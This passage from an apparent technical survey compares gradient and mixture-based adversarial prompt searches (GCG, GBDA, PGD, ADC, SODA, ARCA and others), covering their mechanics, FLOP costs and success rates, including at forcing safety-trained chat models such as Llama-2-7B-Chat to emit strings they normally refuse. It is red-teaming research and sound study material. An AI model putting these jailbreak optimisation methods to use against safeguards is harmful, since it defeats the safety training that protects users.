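The difficulty is getting back to single tokens. In the earlier toy example, with the loss $x^2 + (y - 0.5)^2$ and the tokens u = (1, 0), a = (0, 0), b = (1, 2) and c = (−3, 0), two quite different mixtures both reach the lowest point:

| Mixture | Average embedding | Loss | Token with the largest weight | Loss at that token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 a, 1/4 b, 1/12 c | (0, 0.5) | 0 | a | 0.25 |
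| 1/2 u, 1/4 b, 1/4 c | (0, 0.5) | 0 | u | 1.25 |

The model receives the same vector in both cases, so the loss is the same and does not steer the search toward the first mixture. The second mixture gives no weight to a, the best token. In a real model such as GPT-2 small, which has 50,257 weights per position but only 768 embedding coordinates, the weights can change in far more ways without changing the vector.

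In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded each optimised mixture to its highest-weighted token. Most mixtures had weight spread over many tokens, so rounding changed them a lot.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) looked for a 20-token suffix that would push a model's internal activations towards a state in which it answers in German. Free vectors again did better than real tokens. With free vectors, Gemma 2 2B answered 29 of 30 prompts in German and Qwen3-1.7B answered 28.

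### GBDA and random near-discrete mixtures

GBDA addresses the problem by giving the model mixtures that are already close to single tokens. Guo and colleagues store an unconstrained number $\Theta_{i,v}$ for every position and token, and turn these into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total for that position. They look for a distribution whose random samples have a low loss on average. But drawing a sample is a discrete choice, so gradients can't pass through it.

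The Gumbel-softmax replaces this choice with a smooth approximation. It adds random noise $g_{i,v}$ from a Gumbel distribution to each number, divides by a temperature $T$ and then applies the softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}{\sum_{w \in V} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,w} + g_{i,w})/T\big)}.$$

The noise has a useful property: the token with the largest sum $\Theta + g$ is an exact random draw from the original probabilities. The temperature determines how far this token dominates the mixture. Here is one draw for a vocabulary of three tokens:

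| Token | $\Theta$ | Probability | Noise | Sum | Weight at $T = 1$ | Weight at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 0.67 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.007 |
| second | 1 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.993 |
| third | 0 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.000 |

At the lower temperature the model sees almost exactly the second token. Another draw would usually select the first.

Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps with ten such draws in each. They then sampled prompts of real tokens from the finished distribution and tested up to 100 of them, stopping at the first success. Repeated sampling is necessary because an individual prompt can fail even when the average loss is low. It also helps when a prompt's tokens change on being converted to text and back, which affected about 2% of tokens, because the method can keep drawing until it gets a stable prompt.

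This worked well on classifiers, cutting the accuracy of a GPT-2 news classifier from 94.8% to 6.6%. Finding a prompt that produces an exact target is harder. Suppose that only one 20-token prompt works and that each position gives its correct token a probability of 0.7. GBDA samples the positions independently, so it would draw the whole prompt about once in 1,250 tries, and 100 draws would include it only 8% of the time. If the probability were 0.9 at each position, 100 draws would almost certainly include it. The distribution therefore has to become concentrated, but Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that the Gumbel-softmax does not encourage this. Each sample can be close to a single token while the distribution behind it stays spread out.

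### Projected gradient descent on the weights

Geisler and colleagues drop the noise and the softmax and optimise the weights themselves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to find small changes to an image that fool a classifier. It takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. In their version for prompts, each step goes as follows:

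1. Run the model forward and backward on the current mixtures, and update the weights with the gradient.
2. Move each position's weights to the nearest valid probability vector.
3. If the weights at a position are too spread out, concentrate them.
4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, run the model on this real prompt, and save it if it is the best so far.

The set of valid probability vectors is called the simplex. To get back to it, step 2 subtracts the same number $\psi$ from every weight and sets any negative results to zero:

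$$p_v = \max(s_v - \psi, \, 0), \quad \text{with } \psi \text{ chosen so that } \sum_v p_v = 1.$$

For example, if a gradient step leaves the weights (0.7, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2), then $\psi$ is 0.1 and the result is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), which removes two of the four tokens. A softmax can't remove tokens this way because it never gives a weight of exactly zero.

Step 3 measures spread with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$. This is 0 for a single token and $1 - 1/m$ for an even mixture of $m$ tokens. If the index exceeds a cap $S$, the method moves the weights directly away from the even mixture of the $m$ tokens still in play, until their distance from it is

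$$R = \sqrt{1 - S - 1/m}.$$

The weights (0.6, 0.4) have an index of 0.48. With a cap of 0.32, the method stretches them to (0.8, 0.2), whose index is 0.32. The published pseudocode reverses the comparison with $R$, which is probably a misprint because it would spread weights out instead of concentrating them. Stretching can also make some weights negative when there are more than two tokens. The method then repeats step 2, which may leave the index above the cap for a while.

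PGD can also change the length of the prompt, which GBDA can't. Each position has a number between 0 and 1 that scales the attention on that position, so the search can gradually add or remove a token. If the search goes too long without finding a better real prompt, it restarts from the best one found. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* adds that PGD converts each rounded prompt to text and back before testing it.

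In an example on Falcon-7B-Instruct, the number of tokens with any weight fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position, but Geisler and colleagues note that many steps can still pass before the search finds a better real prompt. The cap on spread seems to contribute little. On Vicuna-7B, the average target loss was 0.092 with neither the cap nor variable length, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both, each with a standard error of about 0.01.

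### ADC and sparsity that follows the loss

Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), the method of Hu and colleagues, also works directly on the weights, but it limits the number of tokens at each position. The limit depends on how close the search is to the target:

$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly}).$$

After each gradient step, the method keeps the $S$ largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales the kept weights to add up to 1. With ten wrong tokens, $S$ is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. With three wrong it is about 20, and with none wrong it is 1.

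When $S$ isn't a whole number, ADC gives different positions different limits. One wrong token makes $S$ about 2.7, so in a 20-token prompt, 14 randomly chosen positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. This avoids rounding every position at once. If a tighter limit makes the model mispredict some target tokens, the count of wrong tokens goes up at the next step and the limit loosens again.

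$S$ still changes in large jumps, since each additional wrong token multiplies it by $e$ (about 2.7). The ADC code in *Claudini* smooths these jumps by using a running average of the count as the exponent, and it uses 2 as the base instead of $e$.

Hu and colleagues compared this rule with fixed limits on two safety-trained models. A classifier judged success, without requiring an exact match. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the adaptive rule succeeded in 96.2% of cases. A fixed limit of one token succeeded in 29.0%, two tokens in 62.3%, and three tokens in none. On Vicuna-7B, limits of two or three tokens did almost as well as the adaptive rule, so no fixed limit suited both models.

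They also argue against using a softmax. If the weights $z_v$ come from a softmax over free numbers $w_v$, the gradient for each free number is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = z_v \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} - \sum_u z_u \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_u} \right).$$

The factor $z_v$ in front makes this gradient tiny for any token whose weight is close to zero. A token that loses its weight early in the search may therefore never regain it, even if it later becomes the best choice. When a method updates the weights directly, a token with zero weight can gain weight as easily as any other.

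### SODA

SODA uses a softmax in spite of this objection. Skapars and colleagues designed it to recover the original prompt, but the same loop can minimise any objective that has a gradient:

1. Set a free number $z_{i,v}$ to zero for every position and token, so that all tokens start with equal weight.
2. Divide the numbers by a temperature of 0.05, apply the softmax to get the weights, and run the model forward and backward on the mixtures.
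3. Update the numbers with a modified version of the optimiser Adam, then shrink them all by a fixed percentage.
4. Take the token with the largest number at each position, run the model on this real prompt, and stop if the objective is zero.
5. Every 50 steps, clear the optimiser's memory. Every 1,500 steps, also replace the free numbers with small random ones.

Adam maintains two running averages, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square. Dividing one by the square root of the other makes the step depend mainly on how consistently the gradient points the same way, and much less on its size. SODA's update is

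$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1) g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2) g^2, \qquad z \leftarrow \lambda \left( z - \gamma \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} \right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $z$, $\gamma$ the step size and $\lambda$ the decay factor. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Standard Adam also has a bias correction, which compensates for both averages starting at zero. SODA leaves it out, which makes the steps after each reset larger. With the published settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.995$, a steady gradient produces a first step of 1.4 times $\gamma$. The steps grow to almost three times $\gamma$ after about a dozen updates and are still twice $\gamma$ at the next reset. With bias correction they would equal $\gamma$ throughout.

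With $\lambda = 0.9$, the decay shrinks the effect of any one update on $z$ to a tenth within 22 steps, so a token keeps a large weight only while recent gradients support it. Decay also pulls all the numbers in $z$ back towards zero, where every token has equal weight. This pull and Adam's division, which enlarges small gradients, probably help SODA avoid the trap that Hu and colleagues describe. The best amount of decay depends on the model. For GPT-2 small, Skapars and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.98$, so an update takes about 114 steps to fade to a tenth.

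### What SODA's ablation shows

Skapars and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see how much each contributes. They used the recovery test described earlier on 10,000 random prompts for TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories.

| Version | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| With Adam's usual bias correction | 45.5% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
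| Without decay | 20.0% |
| Mixtures with standard Adam, no decay or resets | 23.4% |
| Free embeddings with standard Adam, no decay or resets | 24.6% |

The last two rows differ only in the relaxation, and mixtures did no better than free embeddings. Changing the optimiser more than tripled the recovery rate, so the details of the optimiser matter more than the relaxation.

The parts also depend on one another. Removing only the decay left SODA slightly worse than removing all three changes, so resets and larger steps seem to help only when something stops the free numbers from growing. Restoring the bias correction hurt performance about as much as removing the resets, perhaps because omitting the correction and using resets both keep the steps large. If so, a larger step size might make up part of the difference. The free-embedding search used the same step size as full SODA, which suggests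 that Skapars and colleagues did not retune the reduced versions, so the gaps in the table may be larger than they would be after tuning.

The ablation also does not show that the relaxation is unnecessary. Skapars and colleagues suggest that mixtures help by making the other changes possible. Shrinking the numbers behind a mixture returns it to an even blend of all tokens, whereas shrinking a free embedding moves it towards the zero vector, which has no special meaning for the model. They did not test free embeddings with decay and resets.

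Geisler and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, crediting the choice of relaxation with most of PGD's advantage over GBDA. But they compared two kinds of mixture, one with a noisy softmax and one with projected weights, while SODA's ablation compares mixtures with free embeddings. Their simplest version of PGD also tested a real prompt at every step, so its advantage may not come only from the relaxation.

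Other results also suggest that the optimiser matters. Hu and colleagues used a momentum of 0.99, and removing it cut ADC's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 96.2% to 4.0%, a larger drop than a fixed limit of either one or two tokens caused. Varying the step size between 0.1 and 100 made much less difference, with success rates between 83.8% and 96.2%.

In *Claudini*, an AI agent improved ADC while keeping its relaxation. The agent reduced the number of parallel searches from 16 to 6, so that each could run for more steps with the same compute. It also added a milder form of LSGM, the gradient change that also improved GCG. The average loss on random targets fell from 8.62 to 0.41 on Qwen-2.5-7B and also fell on three of the other four models. On Gemma-2-2B it rose from 0.27 to 0.92, so settings that help on one model can hurt on another.

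### Where each method measures the gradient

Mixture searches, PEZ and coordinate searches differ in whether the gradient belongs to a real prompt and whether the search moves from the point where it measured that gradient:

| Method | Gradient measured at | Point that the search moves |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, AutoPrompt | real tokens | the same real tokens |
| PEZ | real tokens | free vectors that may lie some distance away |
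| PGD, ADC, SODA | mixtures | the same mixtures |

PEZ always evaluates a real prompt but applies the gradient to a different point. A mixture search applies the gradient to the point where it was computed, but the loss there may be a poor guide to the loss of any real prompt. PGD, ADC and SODA therefore run an extra forward pass at each step to test the rounded prompt. Coordinate search uses only real tokens, so it has no rounding error, but it has to test many swaps.

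A mixture search can also change every position at once. In the earlier "New York" example, it could shift weight towards "Los" and "Angeles" together, without having to accept "New Angeles" as an intermediate prompt. This isn't guaranteed to work, because the loss may rise along the way.

Hu and colleagues found that ADC slows down once the loss is low, because its steps are large and never shrink. They therefore combined it with GCG in a version called ADC+, which runs eight mixture searches for up to 5,000 steps and, if none succeeds, passes the best prompt to GCG for 100 more steps. ADC+ matched exact strings more often than ADC alone on all three models they tested.

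## What a search costs in compute

A step of GCG runs the model more than 500 times, while a step of PEZ runs it once, so the number of steps is a poor measure of compute. Running time is a better measure, but it depends on the hardware and the program. Recent comparisons therefore use FLOPs, the arithmetic operations performed in a search. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) points out that FLOPs put gradient steps and calls to other models on one scale. Multiplying FLOPs by a factor that depends on the hardware or the rental contract converts them into time, energy or money.

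### Estimating the FLOPs in a step

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives the usual estimate of 2N FLOPs per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass, where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. The forward pass takes 2N because it uses each of these parameters in one multiplication and one addition per token.

*Claudini* uses this estimate with 15 prompt tokens and 10 target tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a forward pass then takes

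$$2 \times 7 \times 10^9 \times 25 = 3.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOPs},$$

and a backward pass takes twice as many. A GCG step with 512 tests needs one forward and one backward pass for the gradient, plus 512 forward passes for the tests. That is equivalent to 515 forward passes, or 1.8 × 10^14 FLOPs. The limit of 10^17 FLOPs per search in *Claudini* therefore pays for about 555 steps. The same sums for other methods give:

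| Method | Forward passes per step | FLOPs per step | Steps for 10^17 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG or AutoPrompt, 512 tests | 515 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 555 |
| ARCA, 32 gradients and 32 tests | 128 | 4.5 × 10^13 | 2,200 |
| PGD, ADC or SODA, one sequence | 4 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 71,000 |
| PEZ, one sequence | 3 | 1.05 × 10^12 | 95,000 |

The estimate leaves out the model's last multiplication, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In GPT-2 small, this multiplication uses 50,257 × 768, or 39 million, parameters, compared with the 85 million included in the estimate. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the omission usually amounts to a few per cent.

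The figure for the backward pass is probably too high for prompt search. It comes from training, where the backward pass computes gradients for the weights as well as for each layer's input. A prompt search doesn't update the weights, so Hu and colleagues count a backward pass as equal to one forward pass. This hardly changes the estimated compute for GCG, but it lowers the estimate for a PEZ step from the equivalent of three forward passes to two.

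The choice also decides whether ADC looks cheaper than GCG. ADC runs 16 searches of up to 5,000 steps each, which is 93% of GCG's compute by Hu and colleagues' count and 124% by the usual one. (Their paper gives GCG's total as 2.57 million forward passes. This must be a misprint for 257,000, since 500 steps of 514 passes come to that number, and only that number gives 93%.)

### Unequal compute in the 2023 comparison

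Zou and colleagues ran GCG and the earlier methods they compared it with for 500 steps each. But GCG and AutoPrompt tested 512 candidates per step, while PEZ and GBDA optimised 16 sequences in parallel for each target, and the best was kept. By the usual estimate, optimising 16 sequences takes the equivalent of 48 forward passes per step, compared with 515 for GCG.

PEZ and GBDA therefore used about a tenth as much compute as GCG, or about a sixteenth if a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass. These figures are calculated from the published settings, not measured. To match GCG's compute by the usual estimate, PEZ would have needed about 170 sequences instead of 16, or about 5,400 steps instead of 500.

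The shortage may have contributed to the poor results of PEZ and GBDA, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because both still did far worse than GCG when *Claudini* gave all methods the same budget. The comparison between GCG and AutoPrompt doesn't have this problem.

### Measured running times

The shortest times for GCG come from short searches. In 2023, the experiments in *What's the Magic Word?* took about 2 minutes per prompt for 7-billion-parameter models on one 80 GB A100, a data-centre GPU. A 40-billion-parameter model took 4 to 8 minutes on four of these GPUs. Each search targeted a single token and ran for only 34 steps of 768 tests, or about 26,000 tests in total, a tenth of the usual number.

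For prompts of up to three tokens, a search without gradients worked better in the same study. This search built the prompt backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary at each new position and keeping the best one. It took 1 to 4 minutes per prompt token on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Hu and colleagues write that GCG can take up to an hour in hard cases. Zhao and colleagues measured 8.9 seconds per step for Llama-2-7B-Chat on one 80 GB A100, with a fixed string as the target. At that speed, a search of the usual 500 steps takes 74 minutes. Vicuna-7B, a model of the same size, took 4.1 seconds per step, or 34 minutes for the same number of steps. Llama also used twice as many FLOPs, probably because the text surrounding its prompt was longer.

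Skapars and colleagues timed SODA on much smaller models. For a seven-token prompt, 1,000 steps took about 12 seconds on TinyStories-33M and 30 seconds on GPT-2 small. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a search that ran for all 100,000 steps took 24.7 minutes, or 15 seconds per 1,000 steps. Each step took only slightly longer on Qwen than on TinyStories-33M, although Qwen has about 90 times as many parameters.

Different hardware may explain part of this. Skapars and colleagues compared models on a 48 GB RTX A6000 and ran their other experiments on a smaller L4. But FLOPs are also a poor guide to running time when a GPU processes too few tokens at once. To run a 7-billion-parameter model on 25 tokens, an A100 must read 14 GB of weights from its memory, which takes about 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond at full speed. Processing several prompts at once spreads the reading time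 over all of them. GCG does this automatically because it tests hundreds of candidates per step, but PEZ and mixture searches must run many searches in parallel to use the GPU as efficiently.

### Memory

Every method needs memory for the 14 GB of weights, but GCG's tests can add a lot to that. Each candidate in a batch needs space for its internal vectors and its scores over the vocabulary. On an A100 with 40 GB, Geisler and colleagues could fit only 256 tests per step on Vicuna-7B and 160 on Falcon-7B, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. A program can save memory without changing the search by splitting 512 tests into smaller groups and running them one after another.

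The token weights in a mixture search take little memory. A prompt with 20 positions and Falcon's 65,000 tokens has 1.3 million weights, or about 5 MB at 32 bits each. The optimiser's two running averages bring this to about 16 MB per prompt, so 25 parallel searches need 0.4 GB. The backward pass usually needs more, because the program must keep internal vectors from every layer until it has computed the gradient. A test needs no gradient, so the program can discard most of these vectors as it goes.

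### Screening candidates with a small model

Tests account for more than 99% of GCG's FLOPs. Probe sampling, the method of Zhao and colleagues, does most of the testing on a much smaller "draft" model. In their main experiments, the draft model was GPT-2 and the large model was Llama-2-7B-Chat or Vicuna-7B. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw $B$ candidates as in GCG, and compute the loss of each one with the draft model.
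2. Pick $k$ of the candidates at random as a probe set, and compute their losses with the large model too.
3. Measure how well the two models agree on the ranking of the probe set, as a score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the $(1-\alpha)B/R$ candidates that the draft model ranks best, where $R$ is a fixed number, and test them on the large model.
5. Adopt the candidate with the lowest loss on the large model, whether it comes from the probe set or from step 4.

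The more the models agree, the fewer candidates the large model has to test. If $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks, the score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{3\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}.$$

The formula gives a score of 0 only when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, although Zhao and colleagues describe 0 as no agreement. Unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average. With $B = 512$ and $R = 8$, step 4 keeps one candidate if the models agree perfectly, 32 if their rankings are unrelated and 64 if they are reversed. So even with a useless draft model, the method skips most of the tests, and it then behaves like GCG with a much smaller batch.

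The draft model adds little compute. By the usual estimate, 512 runs of GPT-2 small take about as many FLOPs as six runs of a 7-billion-parameter model.

For fixed strings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling cut the time per step from 8.9 to 2.2 seconds and the FLOPs from 198 to 44 trillion. On Vicuna-7B, the time fell from 4.1 to 1.7 seconds. The success rate also rose, from 57% to 69% on Llama and from 88% to 91% on Vicuna, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the extra randomness. They tested only 100 strings, so chance could explain a good part of the increase. In *Claudini*, probe sampling ended with only a slightly lower loss than GCG at equal compute.

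Zhao and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, in which a search sometimes accepts a worse prompt. Annealing alone reduced the time on Llama to 2.4 seconds per step, almost as low as probe sampling alone, and combining the two reduced it to 1.4 seconds. Accepting a worse prompt doesn't make a step faster, so the annealing runs probably also tested fewer candidates.

Probe sampling made AutoPrompt only 1.8 times as fast. That experiment used RoBERTa-base to screen candidates for RoBERTa-large, which is only about three times as large, so screening each candidate with the smaller model saved less compute.

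*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the backward pass with a gradient predictor, which saves much less compute. It can cut GCG's FLOPs by at most 0.4% with 512 tests per step, and by about 9% with 20.

### Reusing computation and stopping early

In a model that writes from left to right, the internal vectors for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A program can therefore store the vectors for the unchanged beginning of a text and reuse them, which is called KV caching. If 100 tokens of fixed chat formatting come before a 15-token prompt and a 10-token target, caching the formatting reduces the number of tokens processed in each test from 125 to 25.

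GCG can also reuse the computation for prompt tokens before the changed position. If it picks positions at random, it then has to process 18 of the remaining 25 tokens on average, which saves another 28%. But the amount of work now varies between candidates, which makes it harder to run them in one batch. AutoPrompt avoids this because all its candidates in a step differ at the same position. PEZ and mixture searches can change every position at once, so they can reuse only the computation for the text before the prompt.

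Caching also complicates comparisons between papers. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) accounts for caching when counting FLOPs, while the simple estimate counts every token in every pass.

Another way to save is to stop as soon as a prompt works. For an exact match this check is almost free, because the pass that computes the loss also gives the answer. Early stopping saves nothing when a search fails, however, so the average time depends heavily on how often a method succeeds. Hu and colleagues measured these averages for 574 fixed strings on an A100:

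| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 18.8 min | 21.5 min | 13.9 min |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 min | 3.2 min | 2.0 min |
| Zephyr-7B | 13.7 min | 7.1 min | 4.8 min |

On Llama, ADC took longer than GCG because more of its searches failed and ran to the end.

Judging by these averages, search time also seems to depend heavily on how GCG is implemented. On Llama, 58.7% of the GCG searches failed, and these would have averaged only 32 minutes even if the successful ones had taken no time. The time per step that Zhao and colleagues measured implies 74 minutes for the same number of steps on the same model, and Li, Guo and colleagues reported 85 minutes per prompt. Caching may explain much of the difference. A new method that takes half as long as a published time for GCG may therefore be no faster than a well-written version of GCG.

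### Projected gradient descent against GCG

Geisler and colleagues plotted the probability of the exact target against running time for PGD, GCG and GBDA. The targets were fixed opening phrases, and each experiment used one 40 GB A100. PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time. GBDA hardly ever gave the target a meaningful probability.

The difference in speed per step was much larger. On Vicuna-7B, PGD ran 28.2 steps per second and GCG ran 0.3, but PGD needed many more steps to make the same progress. After a minute, PGD had taken about 1,700 steps and succeeded in 87% of cases, while GCG had taken about 18 steps and succeeded in 83%. Both success rates use a looser measure than exact match.

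PGD's speed is an average over 25 prompts optimised in parallel, so someone who needs only one prompt would see a smaller advantage. Geisler and colleagues also tried 128 random settings for PGD but describe no such tuning for GCG, which benefits considerably from it. In *Claudini*, the two methods reached almost the same average loss with default settings and equal FLOPs. PGD's speed advantage may therefore come partly from tuning and from how efficiently each program used the GPU.

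### Budgets for larger models

Recent experiments on larger open-weight models allow more compute per search. *Claudini* allows 3 × 10^17 FLOPs on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety classifier from OpenAI, and 10^18 on a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.3. For texts of equal length, 10^18 FLOPs allow as many GCG steps on a 70-billion-parameter model as 10^17 FLOPs allow on a 7-billion-parameter model. In practice, the 70-billion-parameter model got fewer steps because it also had to process an instruction and chat formatting. The OpenAI model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so an estimate based on all 20 billion would overstate the compute it needs.

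Measured run times give a rough conversion from these budgets to GPU time. The GCG runs of Zhao and colleagues performed about 2.2 × 10^13 FLOPs per second on an A100. The runs in *What's the Magic Word?* performed roughly 8 × 10^13, if their texts averaged 27 tokens. At these speeds, 10^17 FLOPs take 20 to 75 minutes of A100 time, and 10^18 take 3 to 13 hours. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 GB at 16 bits each, so a search on a model of that size needs at least two 80 GB GPUs.

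If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, a search that uses 10^17 FLOPs costs between $0.70 and $2.50, and one that uses 10^18 costs between $7 and $25. An audit of 1,000 target texts on a 7-billion-parameter model would then cost between $700 and $2,500, and several times as much if the auditor had to repeat each search for different prompt lengths.

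## How often each method reaches the exact target

A search method's success rate depends heavily on the target text. Researchers have tested these methods on English sentences, politicians' names and strings of random tokens. AutoPrompt made the model produce more than half of the names in one experiment but only 3% of the sentences in another.

### English sentences

In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on 100 strings that safety-trained chat models normally avoid writing. The strings came from a collection whose entries range from 3 to 44 tokens and average 16. For each string, every method ran for 500 steps and searched for a 20-token user message. A search succeeded only if the model's output matched the target exactly.

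| Method | Match rate, Vicuna-7B | Loss, Vicuna-7B | Match rate, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

One sentence of the paper puts GCG's match rate on Llama at 55%, but the table of results and the overview both give 57%.

With 100 strings, chance could easily shift GCG's rates by several points, but not by enough to explain its lead. PEZ and GBDA may succeed occasionally despite their scores of zero, because a method that worked on 3% of strings would still have a 5% chance of failing on all 100. On Llama, AutoPrompt succeeded only three times, so the match rates don't clearly show that it does better than PEZ and GBDA.

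AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA do differ in their losses. If these losses are averages per token, AutoPrompt's prompts on Llama gave the target tokens a geometric mean probability of 41%, compared with about 1% for PEZ and GBDA. AutoPrompt therefore often came fairly close to the target, while PEZ and GBDA ended far from it.

Zhao and colleagues also found a rate of 57% for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 strings, but Hu and colleagues found only 41.3% on 574. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 16 points. The first 100 strings may be easier than the rest, or the two programs may differ in a way that affects the success rate.

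### Sentences that the prompt already hints at

Li, Guo and colleagues report a match rate of 87% on Llama-2-7B-Chat for GCG with both of their changes to the gradient, LSGM and LILA, which is 33 points above their GCG baseline. This rate isn't comparable with the 57% above because the two papers' targets differ. Li, Guo and colleagues start with a prompt that contains a request, and their target is the opening of a reply that agrees to it. The target usually repeats much of the request's wording, and the search changes only 20 tokens that follow the request, whereas Zou and colleagues had to build the whole message by search.

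The table gives match rates on 100 targets per model, after 500 steps. "Few tests" means 20 tests per step, or 160 for Phi-3-mini.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 512 tests | 60% | 58% | 95% | 70% |
| GCG, few tests | 54% | 37% | 73% | 60% |
| With LSGM, few tests | 72% | 52% | 93% | 75% |
| With LILA, few tests | 70% | 52% | 83% | 65% |
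| With both, few tests | 87% | 62% | 94% | 81% |

With the same number of tests, the combined method beat plain GCG by 21 to 33 points on every model. Against GCG with the usual 512 tests, it was 27 points ahead on the smaller Llama, 11 ahead on Phi-3-mini and 4 ahead on the larger Llama, but 1 point behind on Mistral. Differences of 1 or 4 points on 100 targets could easily be due to chance. The combined method was much faster than the 512-test version on every model because it tested far fewer swaps.

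The models also differ in how much plain GCG gains from extra testing. Going from 20 tests to 512 raised its match rate by 22 points on Mistral but by only 6 on the smaller Llama. An experiment on one model can therefore mislead about how much a better ranking or more tests would help on another.

### Names of US senators

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA on the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. They ran every method from five random starts, at several prompt lengths, and counted a run as a success if greedy decoding from the prompt gave exactly the name. In a harder version, they allowed only lowercase tokens in the prompt, because many of the nonsensical results were lists of capitalised words.

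| Method | GPT-2, any tokens | GPT-2, lowercase only | GPT-J, any tokens | GPT-J, lowercase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 72% | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| AutoPrompt | 58% | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| GBDA | 5% at most | 5% at most | 5% at most | 5% at most |

ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt grew when the task became harder. On GPT-2, the lowercase rule lowered ARCA's success rate by 17 points and AutoPrompt's by 28, which increased the lead from 14 points to 25.

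A name is a much easier target than a sentence because it has only a few tokens, and the surname is often easy to predict from the first name. The model has also learned from its training text what tends to come before the name. One prompt ARCA found for "Mitt Romney" was "Obama challenger".

Copying can't explain the high success rates, because the program rejected both tokens shared with the name and near-copies of it. For most longer tokens, it excluded any token that began with all but the last letter of a token in the name, ignoring spaces and capitals. Zou and colleagues describe no such rule for their strings, so their searches could put words from the target into the prompt.

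A lack of compute is a less plausible explanation for GBDA's poor result here than in the 2023 test. GBDA ran eight searches in parallel for 200 steps, equivalent to about 4,800 forward passes, while AutoPrompt could use at most about 7,000 on a four-token prompt. Jones and colleagues also tried six learning rates for GBDA and kept the best. But they tested only the prompt formed by the most probable token at each position, whereas Guo and colleagues sampled up to 100 prompts from each finished distribution. Sampling might have turned some of GBDA's near misses into successes.

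### Random tokens

The 2026 benchmark in *Claudini* uses targets of ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Because the earlier tokens don't help predict the later ones, the prompt has to force every token. With an English sentence, the model can often supply the later words once the first few are in place.

The prompt has 15 tokens, with no other text around it. Each of the 33 existing methods could use 10^17 FLOPs per search. The table gives average target losses for some of the methods. None of the methods was developed or tuned on these targets. The Qwen model is Qwen-2.5-7B, and the Llama models are Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

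| Method | Qwen | Llama-2 | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 7.11 |
| Universal triggers | 12.01 | 8.12 | 8.99 | 4.73 | 7.29 | 8.23 |
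| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| *Uniform guess* | *11.9* | *10.4* | *12.5* | *12.5* | *11.8* | *11.8* |

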